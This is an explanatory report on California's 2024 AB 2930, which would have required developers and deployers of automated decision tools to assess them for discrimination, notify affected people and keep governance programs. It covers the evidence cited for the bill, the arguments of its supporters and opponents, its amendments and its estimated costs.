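# California's AB 2930: the 2024 dispute over discrimination by automated decision tools

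## What the bill would have required, and why it was proposed

AB 2930 was a California bill on discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or a college place. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who chaired the State Assembly's privacy committee, introduced it on February 15, 2024. Companies and public agencies that make or use such software would have had to test it for discrimination, tell the people it affects, and stop using it until they had dealt with any risk the tests found. The Assembly passed the bill, but the Senate never took a final vote. KQED's *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct* reports that Bauer-Kahan pulled it after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that it went to the inactive file on August 31, about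 15 minutes before the Legislature adjourned.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024), as amended on June 24 and heard by the Senate Judiciary Committee on July 2, is the fullest version before the August cuts. It defines an automated decision tool as an AI system or service that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. (The bill's last version uses the term "automated decision system" instead.) A consequential decision has a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's life in areas that the bill lists: employment, education, housing, utilities, health care, financial services, parts of criminal justice, government benefits and penalties, voting and several more. A substantial factor is any element of the decision process that can alter the outcome. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies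 a tool, and a deployer is anyone who uses one to make a consequential decision, such as an employer or a lender.

The bill aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it said occurs when an automated decision tool contributes to unlawful discrimination based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected ground. The word "unlawful", which the two sides had fought over, was added in June. It limited the definition to acts that state or federal law already prohibited.

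### The evidence that backers brought

Three cases recur in the arguments for the bill. They differ a good deal in what they measured.

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is probably the best-known case, though it has the fewest figures. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters article (Dastin, 2018), drew on five people familiar with the project. Since 2014 a team had been building programs that scored job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men, and by 2015 Amazon had realized that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, explains that the tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and those of graduates of certain women's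 colleges. Amazon edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral. But it abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not be sure the tool would not learn other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

These accounts give no error rate and no count of women turned away. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930* (2024), the staff analysis for the July hearing, describes Amazon as "deploying" the tool, although the Reuters passage it quotes calls the tool experimental. Arab News (2018), which ran the Reuters article, noted in its summary that the results came back "almost at random", so bias was not the only fault. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much harm hiring software does. It is better evidence of how bias gets in and why deleting the offending words may not remove it. Amazon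 found the bias by checking its own product, and the bill would have made such checks compulsory.

Figures are available for the second case, COMPAS, a score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) compared the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23 percent of white defendants (figures reproduced in mathbabe's *ProPublica report recidivism risk models are racist*, 2016). Yet *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the tool's predictions were right about equally often for both groups, 59 percent of the time for white defendants and 63 percent for Black defendants. Northpointe, the company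 that sold the score, took this as proof that it was unbiased. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to the people it wrongly marks as future criminals.

Both sets of figures can be true at once, as a made-up example shows. Take 100 people from each of two groups, and suppose 50 in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, the score flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of those it flags do reoffend. In group A it then flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend, an error rate of 40 percent. In group B it flags 20 people, including 8 of the 80 who would not reoffend, an error rate of 10 percent. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A. The Broward County figures therefore establish an unequal burden of error, but not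 that the formula used race or that a score lengthened any particular sentence. The choice of measure mattered for AB 2930 because the bill required an analysis of the risk of discrimination without naming a statistic to measure it by.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had built their dataset. The mistake had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent, but it had little effect on the false positive rates, so the main finding held up on this point. Some supporters of the bill described that finding less accurately. Consumer Reports and its allies wrote, in a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that such models wrongly predict Black defendants to be twice as likely to reoffend. The reporters had measured how often the score was wrong about people who did not reoffend.

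The third case concerns mortgages. In 2021, the news outlet The Markup found that lenders in 2019 were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 70 percent for Native American applicants, 50 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 40 percent for Latino applicants. *AB 2930* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the bill's first hearing in April, cites these figures in its discussion of tools that are prone to bias. But the reporters compared decisions from many lenders rather than testing one algorithm, and a lender's decision can combine software, house rules and a loan officer's judgment. The percentages are also relative, so they don't show how often lenders rejected applicants in any group. The study is a good reason to examine lenders' tools, but a regulator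 couldn't use it to decide which tool to stop.

Bauer-Kahan's own case for the bill relied more on the tools' secrecy than on any of these numbers. "The difference with AI is that it's completely opaque," she told Contra Costa News in a statement after the first committee vote. This concern explains why so much of the bill consists of paperwork and disclosure.

### The duties, in order

AB 2930 would have required the developer of an automated decision tool to write an impact assessment, a documented evaluation of the tool, before offering it to customers and every year afterward. The assessment would have had to cover the tool's purpose, its outputs and how they feed into a decision, the kinds of personal information it processes, the risk of algorithmic discrimination, the developer's measures against that risk, and how the developer had checked that the tool was valid, reliable and relevant.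 For tools on the market before January 1, 2025, the first assessment would have been due before January 1, 2026.

The developer would then have had to give each deployer the results, along with a description of the tool's intended uses, its known limitations, the type of data behind it and the deployer's own duties under the law. The developer could withhold trade secrets, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024), as amended on July 3, a day after the hearing, added a requirement to disclose that it was doing so and on what basis.

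The deployer would also have had to complete an assessment before first use and every year after that. This assessment would have had to go further than the developer's on which personal characteristics the tool measures, why they are relevant to the decision, and whether a less discriminatory method would do. The bill waived the assessment before first use if the deployer used the tool only as the developer intended and did not substantially modify it, and if the developer had done its own assessment and handed over the documents. As worded, the waiver covers only the assessment "before using" the tool, so the yearly ones would still have been required. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo for the state's privacy regulator, Mahoney (2024) nevertheless summarized the waiver as an exemption from the whole assessment requirement,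 so the drafting was perhaps not clear enough.

Under the bill's strictest rule, if an assessment found a "reasonable risk" of algorithmic discrimination, the developer could not offer the tool and the deployer could not use it until someone had mitigated the risk. The rule depended entirely on what companies wrote about their own products, because the bill required no outside auditor and did not define "reasonable risk" or "mitigated".

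People on the receiving end would have had four entitlements, all of them against the deployer:

- Notice before the decision, with the tool's purpose, the characteristics it measures, how its outputs count, and a summary of the latest impact assessment.
- An explanation afterward of the main factors that led to the decision and of the part that the tool played.
- A chance to correct wrong personal data that the tool had processed.
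- An alternative process on request, but only where the decision rested solely on the tool's output, and only if the alternative was technically feasible.

The bill would also have required companies to maintain a governance program, meaning a standing set of safeguards against discrimination. At least one named employee had to run it, with authority to tell the employer that a tool broke the law, and the employer had to look into the complaint promptly. The program included a yearly review, and the company had to keep its assessments for five years. Developers and deployers also had to publish a summary of the tools they offered or used and how they managed the risks.

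The bill would have exempted deployers with fewer than 55 employees from the assessments and the governance program, unless their tool had affected more than 999 people in the previous calendar year. The duty to notify and explain would still have applied to them, so a ten-person rental agency with a tenant-screening tool would have had to write to applicants. Developers would have had no exemption for size. The bill would not have covered cybersecurity technology, and state agencies could have phased in their compliance until 2031.

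The bill would have let the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes and enforces rules under the state's consumer privacy law, demand any impact assessment a company had performed. A company that did not supply it within 30 days would have risked an administrative fine of up to $10,000 per violation, with each further day it used the tool counting as a new violation. The Attorney General, local public attorneys and the Civil Rights Department, which enforces the state's employment, housing and other anti-discrimination laws, could have sued over any breach of the bill. A court could have ordered the company to stop and awarded legal costs, and could have added a civil penalty of $25,000 per violation if the violation involved algorithmic discrimination.

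The bill also had a 45-day cure period that applied only to injunctions, though the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed it simply as a right to cure. A public attorney who wanted an injunction, a court order to stop, had to give the company 45 days' written notice. If the company fixed the problem in that time and swore under penalty of perjury that it had, it could not face the injunction claim. The clause did not protect the company from the $25,000 penalty or the daily fines.

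### A résumé-ranking tool

Suppose a company with 200 employees buys software that ranks résumés, and a recruiter reads the ranking and chooses whom to hire. The vendor is the developer, and the company is the deployer. The company is well above the 55-employee threshold.

The bill covers the tool even though a human makes the choice, because hiring is on the list of consequential decisions and a ranking can alter the outcome. If 300 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 30 résumés, the ranking rules out the other 270. The bill as introduced covered only tools that were a "controlling factor", and the company might have argued that the recruiter was in control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that several groups thought this standard was too high, and Bauer-Kahan replaced the phrase in April. Consumer Reports listed the later definition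 of "substantial factor" as one of the changes that strengthened the bill.

The company can skip the assessment before first use if it uses the software as the vendor intends and has the vendor's documents. But if it retrains the software on its own past hires, as Amazon's team did with old résumés, it has probably made a substantial modification, and the waiver would no longer apply.

The company must notify each applicant before it uses the ranking, and afterward must provide an explanation and a chance to correct wrong data. No applicant can opt out, because the recruiter's judgment means the decision does not rest solely on the tool's output. This applies even to someone ranked 250th whose résumé the recruiter never opens. The company could argue, with some justification, that the recruiter was free to open it. If the software had automatically rejected applicants below a cutoff, they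 would have had a right to an alternative where technically feasible.

Suppose the privacy agency requests the company's completed yearly assessment, and the company does not respond within 30 days but keeps using the software to rank résumés for another 20. Each day of use would be a separate violation with a fine of up to $10,000, so the total could reach $200,000, even if no one showed that the software had discriminated against anybody. If it had discriminated, the $25,000 penalty would apply. The bill does not settle whether a ranking that unlawfully disfavors 40 applicants is one violation, with a $25,000 penalty, or 40 violations, with penalties totaling $1 million.

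### Where the text came from

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out five principles for the design and use of automated systems. CalMatters (2025) reports that Bauer-Kahan took the bill's principles from it, and the April analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection matches four of them to clauses. It matches "safe and effective systems" to the impact assessments, and "algorithmic discrimination protections" to the governance program and the ban. The bill kept "notice and explanation" almost unchanged but narrowed "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". The *Blueprint* would let people opt out in favor of a human "where appropriate", while the bill allowed this only for decisions made without any human involvement. The committee's list omits the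 fifth principle, data privacy.

Eric He's *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* (Politico, 2024) reported that the bill's text resembled draft language that Workday, a maker of workforce-management software, had been promoting in several states. A Workday vice president said the company was "pleased to have contributed".

AB 2930 was based on Bauer-Kahan's bill from the previous year, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 331* (2023). Two policy committees passed that bill, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost, then held it. AB 2930 kept most of its provisions, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection identified three differences.

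AB 331 would have let individuals sue deployers for damages from 2026, if they could prove that the tool had discriminated and had caused them actual harm. AB 2930 dropped this private right of action but left people free to sue under existing civil-rights laws. It also would have let public attorneys seek the $25,000 penalty, which AB 331 did not include.

AB 331 would also have required companies to send every impact assessment to the Civil Rights Department within 60 days of finishing it. AB 2930 as introduced would have required them to send an assessment only within seven days of a request from the department, so the department would have had to suspect a problem before it saw any assessments.

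Unlike AB 331, AB 2930 as introduced did not let the department share assessments with other state bodies. Committee staff saw that this left it unclear how prosecutors, who were to bring the lawsuits, would get the evidence.

Business groups had asked for the biggest of these changes. Eric He reported that dozens of trade groups, in a 2023 letter, had called private lawsuits "highly problematic and chilling" and had objected to requiring a company that cured a violation to promise never to repeat it. The 2024 bill also dropped that requirement. Bauer-Kahan soon reversed only one of the changes, the ban on sharing assessments. Her April amendments let the Civil Rights Department give assessments to prosecutors and file its own lawsuits.

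## The arguments of supporters, business opponents and civil-liberties critics

Fifteen labor, consumer and civil-rights groups took a position of "support, if amended", meaning that they liked the idea of the bill but thought the draft too weak. In an April 3 letter, Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), they made about twenty requests, including that Bauer-Kahan let the Civil Rights Department share assessments. TechEquity Action, the Greenlining Institute, Equal Rights Advocates, Legal Aid at Work and the Center for Democracy and Technology also signed the letter.

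### Supporters who wanted a stronger bill

The groups argued that people can't contest automated decisions they don't know about. Someone turned down for an apartment may not know that software scored the application, let alone what the score measured, so the right to sue for discrimination is of little use. The groups argued that companies therefore had to test their tools before anyone was harmed. They pointed out that under the first draft, an employer could start using a tool on January 3, 2025, and finish its first assessment on January 2, 2026.

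Their main demands, with the reasons they gave, were:

- Cover any tool that is a "contributing factor" in a decision. Under the draft's "controlling factor" test, a developer could escape with a disclaimer in its marketing, and a deployer could have an employee rubber-stamp the output.
- Require independent auditors with full access to the tool, because companies that assess themselves have reason to go easy.
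- Test for every kind of discrimination. The draft looked only for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule hits one group harder. The groups also wanted checks for deliberate unequal treatment, for traits that stand in for race or sex, and for barriers to disabled people.
- Give people a specific explanation they can act on, and let them opt out even when a human signs off on the result.
- Restore the private right of action, because public attorneys lack the resources to pursue every case.
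- Remove the right to cure. The groups blamed a similar clause in the state's privacy law for the fact that it had produced one enforcement action in four years.
- Send every assessment to the Civil Rights Department, and drop the special protection for trade secrets.
- State that the bill leaves other civil-rights laws intact and that complying with it is no defense under them.
- Leave out the management of existing employees.

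The last demand would have narrowed the bill. The groups argued that software that sets workers' pace or assigns their shifts does harm unrelated to discrimination, and that unions should help write separate rules for it. But they wanted the hiring provisions extended to cover targeted job advertisements and software that picks out potential candidates who haven't applied.

Consumer Reports and its allies argued that a narrow definition invites evasion. They cited a study of New York City's law on hiring tools, which covers only tools that dominate a decision. The study found that few companies carried out the required audits or made the required disclosures. The narrow definition could explain this, but so could employers simply ignoring the law.

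By July most of the signers had moved to full support. They had won a broader definition, an explanation after the decision and a clause protecting other laws, but not independent auditors, private lawsuits, automatic filing or a wider opt-out. The California Nurses Association was still holding out for on-the-job management to be removed, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

### Microsoft and Workday

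Two technology companies supported the bill without conditions at its first hearing on April 16. Microsoft told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill matched the company's framework for responsible AI, and that a law was necessary because "not all organizations will adopt responsible practices voluntarily". Such a law would also have required Microsoft's competitors to do work that Microsoft said it already did. Workday, whose draft language the bill resembled, thought that waiting to see how AI developed was unworkable. It liked that the bill dealt only with discrimination, because bills that try to settle every question about AI tend to fail.

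A week later, neither company was listed as a supporter. Assembly Judiciary Committee staff listed one unconditional supporter for the April 23 hearing, Secure Justice, a Bay Area nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of state power. The July list of supporters didn't include either company. Their absence proves little by itself, because the July list of opponents also omits the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and TechNet, a technology trade group, which had both fought the bill in the spring. But a CalMatters story that KQED carried after the session named Microsoft, along with Google, Meta and OpenAI, among the opponents that had lobbied on the bill.

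CalMatters gave no reason for Microsoft's change of position, and the company does not seem to have explained it publicly. It may have been reacting to amendments Bauer-Kahan made on April 22, between the two hearings. They widened the definition of a tool and for the first time barred developers from offering discriminatory ones. Both amendments would have mattered to a company that sells AI systems, but the connection is a guess.

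### Business opponents

The Computer and Communications Industry Association's (CCIA) *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2024) is the fullest statement of the business case. A CalChamber policy advocate wrote it on behalf of CalChamber and other trade associations, including TechNet, CCIA, and groups for insurers, retailers, hotels, real estate agents and staffing agencies. KQED reported that nearly 100 individual companies opposed the bill, among them Pfizer, Blue Shield of California and the dating app Bumble.

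The associations said they shared the bill's goal. They also thought automated tools could discriminate less than people do, so a law that discouraged companies from using them might leave more bias in place. They thanked Bauer-Kahan for removing the bill's provision for private lawsuits but objected to most of the remaining provisions.

The associations' broadest complaint was about scope. The bill covered 11 subject areas, and they argued that each was complicated enough for its own bill. They asked whether a small firm that checks its appointment calendar to see if it can fit in a job interview has used a tool to make a consequential decision. It probably hasn't, because the bill covered only AI systems, and the version they were criticizing covered only those developed or modified for such decisions. But the supporters wanted the requirement that a system be developed or modified for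 such decisions removed, and by June it was gone. The objection was therefore stronger against the later version than against the one the associations had read.

The business associations disliked the opt-out even more. The bill allowed it only where "technically feasible", and the associations replied that anything is feasible with enough time and money. They gave the example of an emergency room that has to stop treatment to tell patients about its triage software and let them opt out. This is a weak argument against the opt-out, which applied only to decisions based solely on the tool, since a nurse or doctor normally has a say in triage. The objection to notifying patients is stronger, because the duty to notify people beforehand also covered tools that only assist in a decision. In CCIA's *Floor Alert*, an undated appeal to legislators that followed the April amendments, the business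 coalition added that people could opt out even if the company had already dealt with the tool's risks.

The associations objected that a developer can't foresee everything its customers will do with a tool, and that a customer may not understand how the tool works internally. Yet the draft required each to write a full assessment every year, even if nothing had changed. They also said the assessments would become "fodder for litigation" if outsiders could obtain them. A company that expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read its assessment has a reason to write a bland one, so the associations asked for a complete exemption from the state's public records law, which they got in June. Consumer Reports and its allies had wanted no new exemption because they considered those already in the records law sufficient.

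The associations wanted the Attorney General to be the only enforcer. The draft also gave enforcement powers to district attorneys, county counsels, city attorneys and the Civil Rights Department, and CCIA and its co-signers feared that one county would punish what another allowed. They compared the $10,000 administrative fine with the $2,500 that the state's privacy law sets for an unintentional violation. They also asked whether one flaw in an assessment would count as a single violation or as one for each person the tool had affected.

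Assembly Judiciary Committee staff were not persuaded. They expected prosecutors to rely on assessments the Civil Rights Department had collected, and thought offices with limited resources were unlikely to bring weak cases. A company could avoid the administrative fine by handing over its assessment when asked. The staff did not settle how to count violations, which could have determined whether a penalty was minor or ruinous.

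The associations also feared overlapping rules. They wanted the bill to stop cities and counties from writing their own, and they complained that two state bodies were already drafting regulations on automated decisions. Mahoney, writing for staff of one of those bodies, the California Privacy Protection Agency, also warned that businesses subject to both the bill and the agency's draft rules would face "a great deal of confusion". But she recommended supporting the bill if the legislature gave the agency power to enforce it and extended the opt-out to decisions in which a tool played a substantial role.

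Banks, insurers and hospitals also argued that they were already regulated. TechNet told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that financial supervisors expect institutions to manage the risks of any technology, whether or not the rules mention AI. Separate coalitions for health care, finance and insurance asked for exemptions on similar grounds. This is a reasonable argument against requiring the same paperwork twice. But The Markup's mortgage figures raise doubts about whether the existing rules work, because regulators already supervised that industry, although the figures could not show whether software was to blame.

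### Civil-liberties critics

Two organizations opposed the bill even though they might have been expected to side with Consumer Reports. ACLU California Action was listed as a registered opponent for the July hearing and still on August 28. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, had opposed the bill since April, and Assembly Judiciary Committee staff quoted its letter at length.

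EFF objected mainly that the bill applied one set of rules to both private companies and public agencies, and to hiring, lending, schools and parole. It accepted that some general principles might hold in all these contexts, but thought that how to apply them depends heavily on the setting. It suggested narrower bills, written with civil-rights lawyers, workers and specialists in each field.

EFF gave the example of warehouses, where California law already restricts how employers use data on individual workers' speed. AB 2930 covered software that assigns tasks to employees but had none of those restrictions, and EFF could not tell how the bill and the existing law would fit together. It had the same concern about the Unruh Civil Rights Act, the state's broad ban on discrimination by businesses. EFF worried that a new definition of discrimination that applied only to algorithms might weaken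 existing protections, and that courts would spend years working out how the two laws related.

EFF also criticized the "controlling factor" test, in terms similar to the supporters'. It wrote that companies could "self-certify their way out of regulation" and that the people affected would never learn that a tool had been involved.

The rights groups agreed on much of what was wrong with the first draft but disagreed about how to respond. Consumer Reports and its allies negotiated for changes and accepted a bill that met some of their demands. EFF stayed opposed after Bauer-Kahan replaced the "controlling factor" test and added a clause protecting other laws. Those changes did not address EFF's objection to one standard for everything. That objection is probably the best explanation for its position in July, but it explains less by late August, when the bill dealt mainly with employment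 and EFF was still listed as an opponent.

### Whether existing law is enough

Google argued that existing law was sufficient because anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. In a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, the company objected to a definition of algorithmic discrimination based on "unjustified" differences in treatment, a word with no settled meaning in California's civil-rights law. Google argued that this would hold software to a stricter standard than human decision-makers, so an employer might break the law by using a tool to make a choice that a manager could lawfully have made alone. CalChamber made the same argument, and its *Automated Decision-Making Tools* later repeated that businesses can already be held responsible for algorithmic discrimination.

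In a CalMatters story that KQED carried, Bauer-Kahan said that existing anti-discrimination protections were strong but that "under these systems we need more information."

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer whose tool passes 300 of the men and 150 of the women. Women pass at half the rate of men, which would be a good reason to investigate. But each of the 850 rejected women sees only her own rejection, which isn't unusual when most applicants are rejected. Only the employer or its vendor can see both rates, and without a duty to test, they may never have calculated them, which makes a law against the discrimination hard to use.

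Bauer-Kahan came to accept Google's main point about the definition, and the June amendments replaced "unjustified" with "unlawful". Google also wanted the definition to cover tools that "result in" discrimination, but the amendments kept the phrase "contributes to". Assembly Judiciary Committee staff had conceded in April that state law arguably prohibited discrimination in all the fields the bill listed, though they doubted that any one statute covered them all.

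Once the definition was tied to existing law, the dispute was mostly about whether companies should have to look for discrimination and report what they found. Google also made a concession on this point. In its letter, it suggested that lawmakers could amend the existing civil-rights statutes to cover AI explicitly, and that companies could be punished under those statutes for failing to meet requirements on impact assessments, governance and transparency, a position well short of saying that current law was sufficient.

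Bauer-Kahan's reply to Google is partly convincing, but the bill would have provided less information than she implied. Applicants would have received a summary of the assessment, and the public could not have requested the full document. The privacy agency would have seen the full document only on request, and could then have shared it with the public attorneys whom Consumer Reports and its allies considered too stretched to enforce the law alone.

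### Which tools to cover

The Consumer Technology Association, another trade group, objected that companies would have to assess "any" tool they used for a consequential decision, even if it posed no significant risk. It wanted duties only for the uses that threatened people most. Microsoft had expressed a similar view while supporting the bill, and Workday described the bill as a framework for high-risk AI, so both seem to have thought that it was already limited to such uses.

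The bill's list of consequential decisions already excluded low-risk tools, such as those that recommend films. Internet.Works, a coalition of online platforms whose position was "oppose unless amended", acknowledged this but asked for a further risk-based limit within each listed area. It proposed keeping the "controlling factor" test and defining such a factor as one "weighted more than all other factors combined".

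That definition of a controlling factor would have exempted many tools. If an AI-generated score makes up 45 percent of a lender's formula and the other 55 percent is split among income, savings and length of employment, the score may well be the largest item and decide thousands of applications, yet it would not be a controlling factor. The bill's later test, whether an element can alter the outcome, is too broad. A score with a weight of 2 percent can tip an application at the cutoff, so on a literal reading the lender would have to assess it as well. Bauer-Kahan had said that she didn't want to cover algorithms with a minor role, but this test excluded only those that could never change a result.

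Limiting the duties to high-risk tools is also difficult in practice, because someone has to decide which tools qualify. Amazon's engineers found the bias in their hiring program only by examining its scores. If a company may skip the assessment for any tool it considers harmless, it will also skip it for harmful tools it has misjudged. A legislature can avoid this by naming the risky uses itself, as AB 2930 did in broad terms and as EFF wanted done field by field. The business groups fairly objected that the bill's terms were too broad, but they were less clear about who should write narrower ones.

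### What "mitigating" a risk would permit

Google feared that the bill would hold software to a stricter standard than people. Senate Appropriations Committee staff raised the opposite fear in August. They wrote that existing law bans unlawful discrimination outright, whereas AB 2930 would let a company keep using a tool after finding a reasonable risk of discrimination, provided that the risk had been "mitigated". The developer would identify the risk and, presumably, decide when it had been mitigated enough. The staff could not tell how much risk was reasonable or how much of it had to be removed. They concluded that the bill might permit a machine to discriminate in ways that would be illegal for a person, and that the state could probably deal with the problem under existing laws at less expense.

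In April, Bauer-Kahan added a clause making the bill's rights, remedies and penalties cumulative, so that they would not supersede those in other laws. The clause named the Unruh Act and the Fair Employment and Housing Act, which bans discrimination in jobs and housing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee took this to mean that complying with AB 2930 would have no bearing on a case under another statute.

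AB 2930 might allow the employer whose tool passed women at half the rate of men to use it again if the vendor adjusted it until women passed at 70 percent of the men's rate and declared the risk mitigated. A rejected woman could still sue under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, and the employer would have to defend the remaining gap on the same terms as before. The Appropriations staff seem to have been wrong on this point, or to have overlooked the clause, which they did not mention.

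The clause gave less protection than Consumer Reports and its allies had requested, though. They had wanted the bill to preserve other laws and to state that compliance with the bill was no defense under them. The clause expressly preserved other laws but only implied that compliance was no defense. A court would probably have read it that way, but an employer could still have offered its assessment as evidence that it had taken care.

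The staff's questions about "mitigated" are harder to answer for AB 2930's own ban. As introduced, the bill prohibited using a tool that results in algorithmic discrimination. By July the ban depended on what a company's own assessment found, and the bill did not define "mitigated". A company whose careful testing found discrimination might have had to withdraw its tool, while a competitor that tested badly and found no discrimination could have kept selling.

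## How the bill was amended and why it was dropped

Lawmakers amended AB 2930 eight times between April 22 and August 28, 2024, according to LegiScan's page tracking the bill's versions, *Automated decision systems* (2024). The bill won every committee vote and its one floor vote. Until August, some amendments widened the bill and others eased the burden on companies and agencies.

| Version | Areas covered | Discrimination | Public agencies | Enforcers | Penalties |
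|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 15 | Employment, housing, credit, health care and others | "Unjustified" | State and local | Attorney General and local public attorneys; Civil Rights Department for fines | $10,000 fine; $25,000 civil penalty |
| April 22 and 24 | Same | Same | Same | Civil Rights Department can also sue | Same |
| May 16 and June 3 | Same | Same | State agencies phased in by 2031 | Same | Same |
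| June 24 and July 3 | Same, with more decisions in education | "Unlawful" | Same | Privacy agency takes over assessments and fines | Same |
| August 15 | Employment, plus government benefits and penalties | Same | None | Civil Rights Department only | $25,000 civil penalty only |
| August 28 | Same | Same | None | Same, and the department can request assessments again | Same |

### From February to the Assembly vote

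The Assembly's privacy committee passed the bill 8–3 on April 16, and amendments on April 22 mostly strengthened it. The February draft covered only tools "specifically developed and marketed" to be a controlling factor in a decision. Bauer-Kahan removed "and marketed" and replaced "controlling" with "substantial", but she did not define a substantial factor until June. The amended bill required companies to assess a new tool before first using it, while the February draft had given them until January 2026. It also required them to keep assessments for five years instead of two.

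The same amendments gave the Civil Rights Department the power to share assessments with prosecutors. The first draft had probably left this out by mistake, since it required the department to redact trade secrets from assessments shared under "subdivision (d)", which did not exist.

The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9–2 on April 23, and the next day's version let the department write regulations. On May 8 the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file. Each house's appropriations committee puts bills above a cost threshold on such a file and later decides on all of them at one hearing, without public testimony. It can pass, amend or hold a bill without giving reasons. Bauer-Kahan's 2023 bill had died on the Assembly committee's suspense file.

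This time the committee passed the bill 11–4 on May 16, with an amendment that gave state agencies more time. Agencies would have had to list their existing tools by January 2026, and the Civil Rights Department would have set a schedule by January 2027, starting with the riskiest tools and ending in 2031. Committee staff had estimated that compliance could cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The amendment spread the cost over more years, but the Assembly's floor analysis still gave a similar figure for reaching compliance, with unknown costs after that.

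The full Assembly passed AB 2930 by 50 votes to 14 on May 21. All 14 opponents were Republicans. Another 16 members, 12 of them Democrats, did not vote.

The May version had counted state agencies both as ordinary deployers, whose duties began at once, and as "state government deployers," which had up to 2031 to comply. The June 3 amendments removed state agencies from the first group. They also introduced the waiver of the deployer's assessment before first use, which significantly reduced the burden on employers that buy off-the-shelf software.

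### The June rewrite

The June 24 version was the largest rewrite before August. Business groups got "unjustified" discrimination changed to "unlawful" discrimination. They also got a full exemption from the public records law for assessments sent to the state, where earlier versions had protected only trade secrets. The employee threshold for small deployers rose from 25 to 55, and companies would have 30 days instead of seven to hand over an assessment. The bill also no longer gave the Civil Rights Department power to write regulations.

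Supporters also gained a good deal from the June amendments. LegiScan's marked-up copy of the text shows that people would now get an explanation after a decision and a chance to correct their data. Developers would have to give deployers the results of their assessments, and deployers would have to consider whether a less discriminatory method would work. The bill was also changed to treat a deployer's contractors and agents as deployers.

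The most important June change may have been to the definition of a tool, which no longer had to be built or modified for consequential decisions. Before June, the bill probably did not cover a manager who pasted résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asked it to rank them. Under the June text, the chatbot was covered if its ranking could alter the outcome. The company that made the chatbot might have counted as a developer and had to write its own assessment.

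The California Senate Judiciary Committee called the amendments "a reasonable compromise" and credited them with moving several groups from conditional to full support. It passed the bill 9–2 on July 2. Its staff suggested narrowing the exemption for cybersecurity technology, which Bauer-Kahan had just widened to include software that detects fraud or "any illegal activity". Colorado's law has a similar exemption but excludes technology used in consequential decisions. Bauer-Kahan never added that limit, so an employer might have claimed the exemption for software that screened job applicants for fraud.

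### Overlap with the privacy agency's draft rules

The June version gave the California Privacy Protection Agency a role in enforcing the bill while the agency was still drafting its own rules on automated decisions, which state law required it to write. Mahoney wrote in her July 11 memo that this could cause confusion, and that the two sets of requirements might differ even more if lawmakers later amended the bill.

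The overlap was partial because the draft rules and the bill had different criteria for which companies they covered. The draft rules applied to businesses that had $25 million in annual revenue, bought, sold or shared the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers, or earned half their revenue from selling or sharing it. AB 2930's assessment threshold depended on the number of employees and the number of people a tool affected. An employer with 200 staff and $40 million in revenue could have had to comply with both, while one with 200 staff, $15 million in revenue and little consumer data would have had to comply only with the bill.

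To avoid the duplicate paperwork, Mahoney proposed that an assessment done under another law should count if it met the same requirements. She also wanted the bill to allow but not require the agency to write rules under it. Bauer-Kahan had adopted the agency's suggestions on notices but said she needed more time to consider the rest. None of the later versions included the proposal on assessments.

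The agency also raised a legal risk. Voters had created the agency through Proposition 24, a 2020 ballot measure that the Legislature can change only in ways that further the measure's purposes. The June version of AB 2930 declared that the bill did so, but the agency told Senate Appropriations Committee staff that conflicting legislation would be void and that it expected to spend money on litigation to settle the uncertainty.

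### The cost estimates

The Senate Appropriations Committee put AB 2930 on its own suspense file on August 5. Its staff gave these estimates for the July version:

- **Courts:** about $14.7 million in the first year and $13.3 million a year afterward. Courts use automated tools in bail and sentencing decisions and to recommend reductions in fines.
- **Privacy agency:** about $3 million in the first year, $4.3 million in the second and $2 million a year after that, including seven permanent staff.
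- **Civil Rights Department:** from the low millions to the low tens of millions a year, mostly to investigate complaints and bring cases.
- **Health and Human Services:** from the low millions to the tens of millions a year.
- **Other state agencies:** probably tens of millions a year for each agency.
- **Local agencies:** probably tens of millions a year for each agency, and possibly billions altogether.

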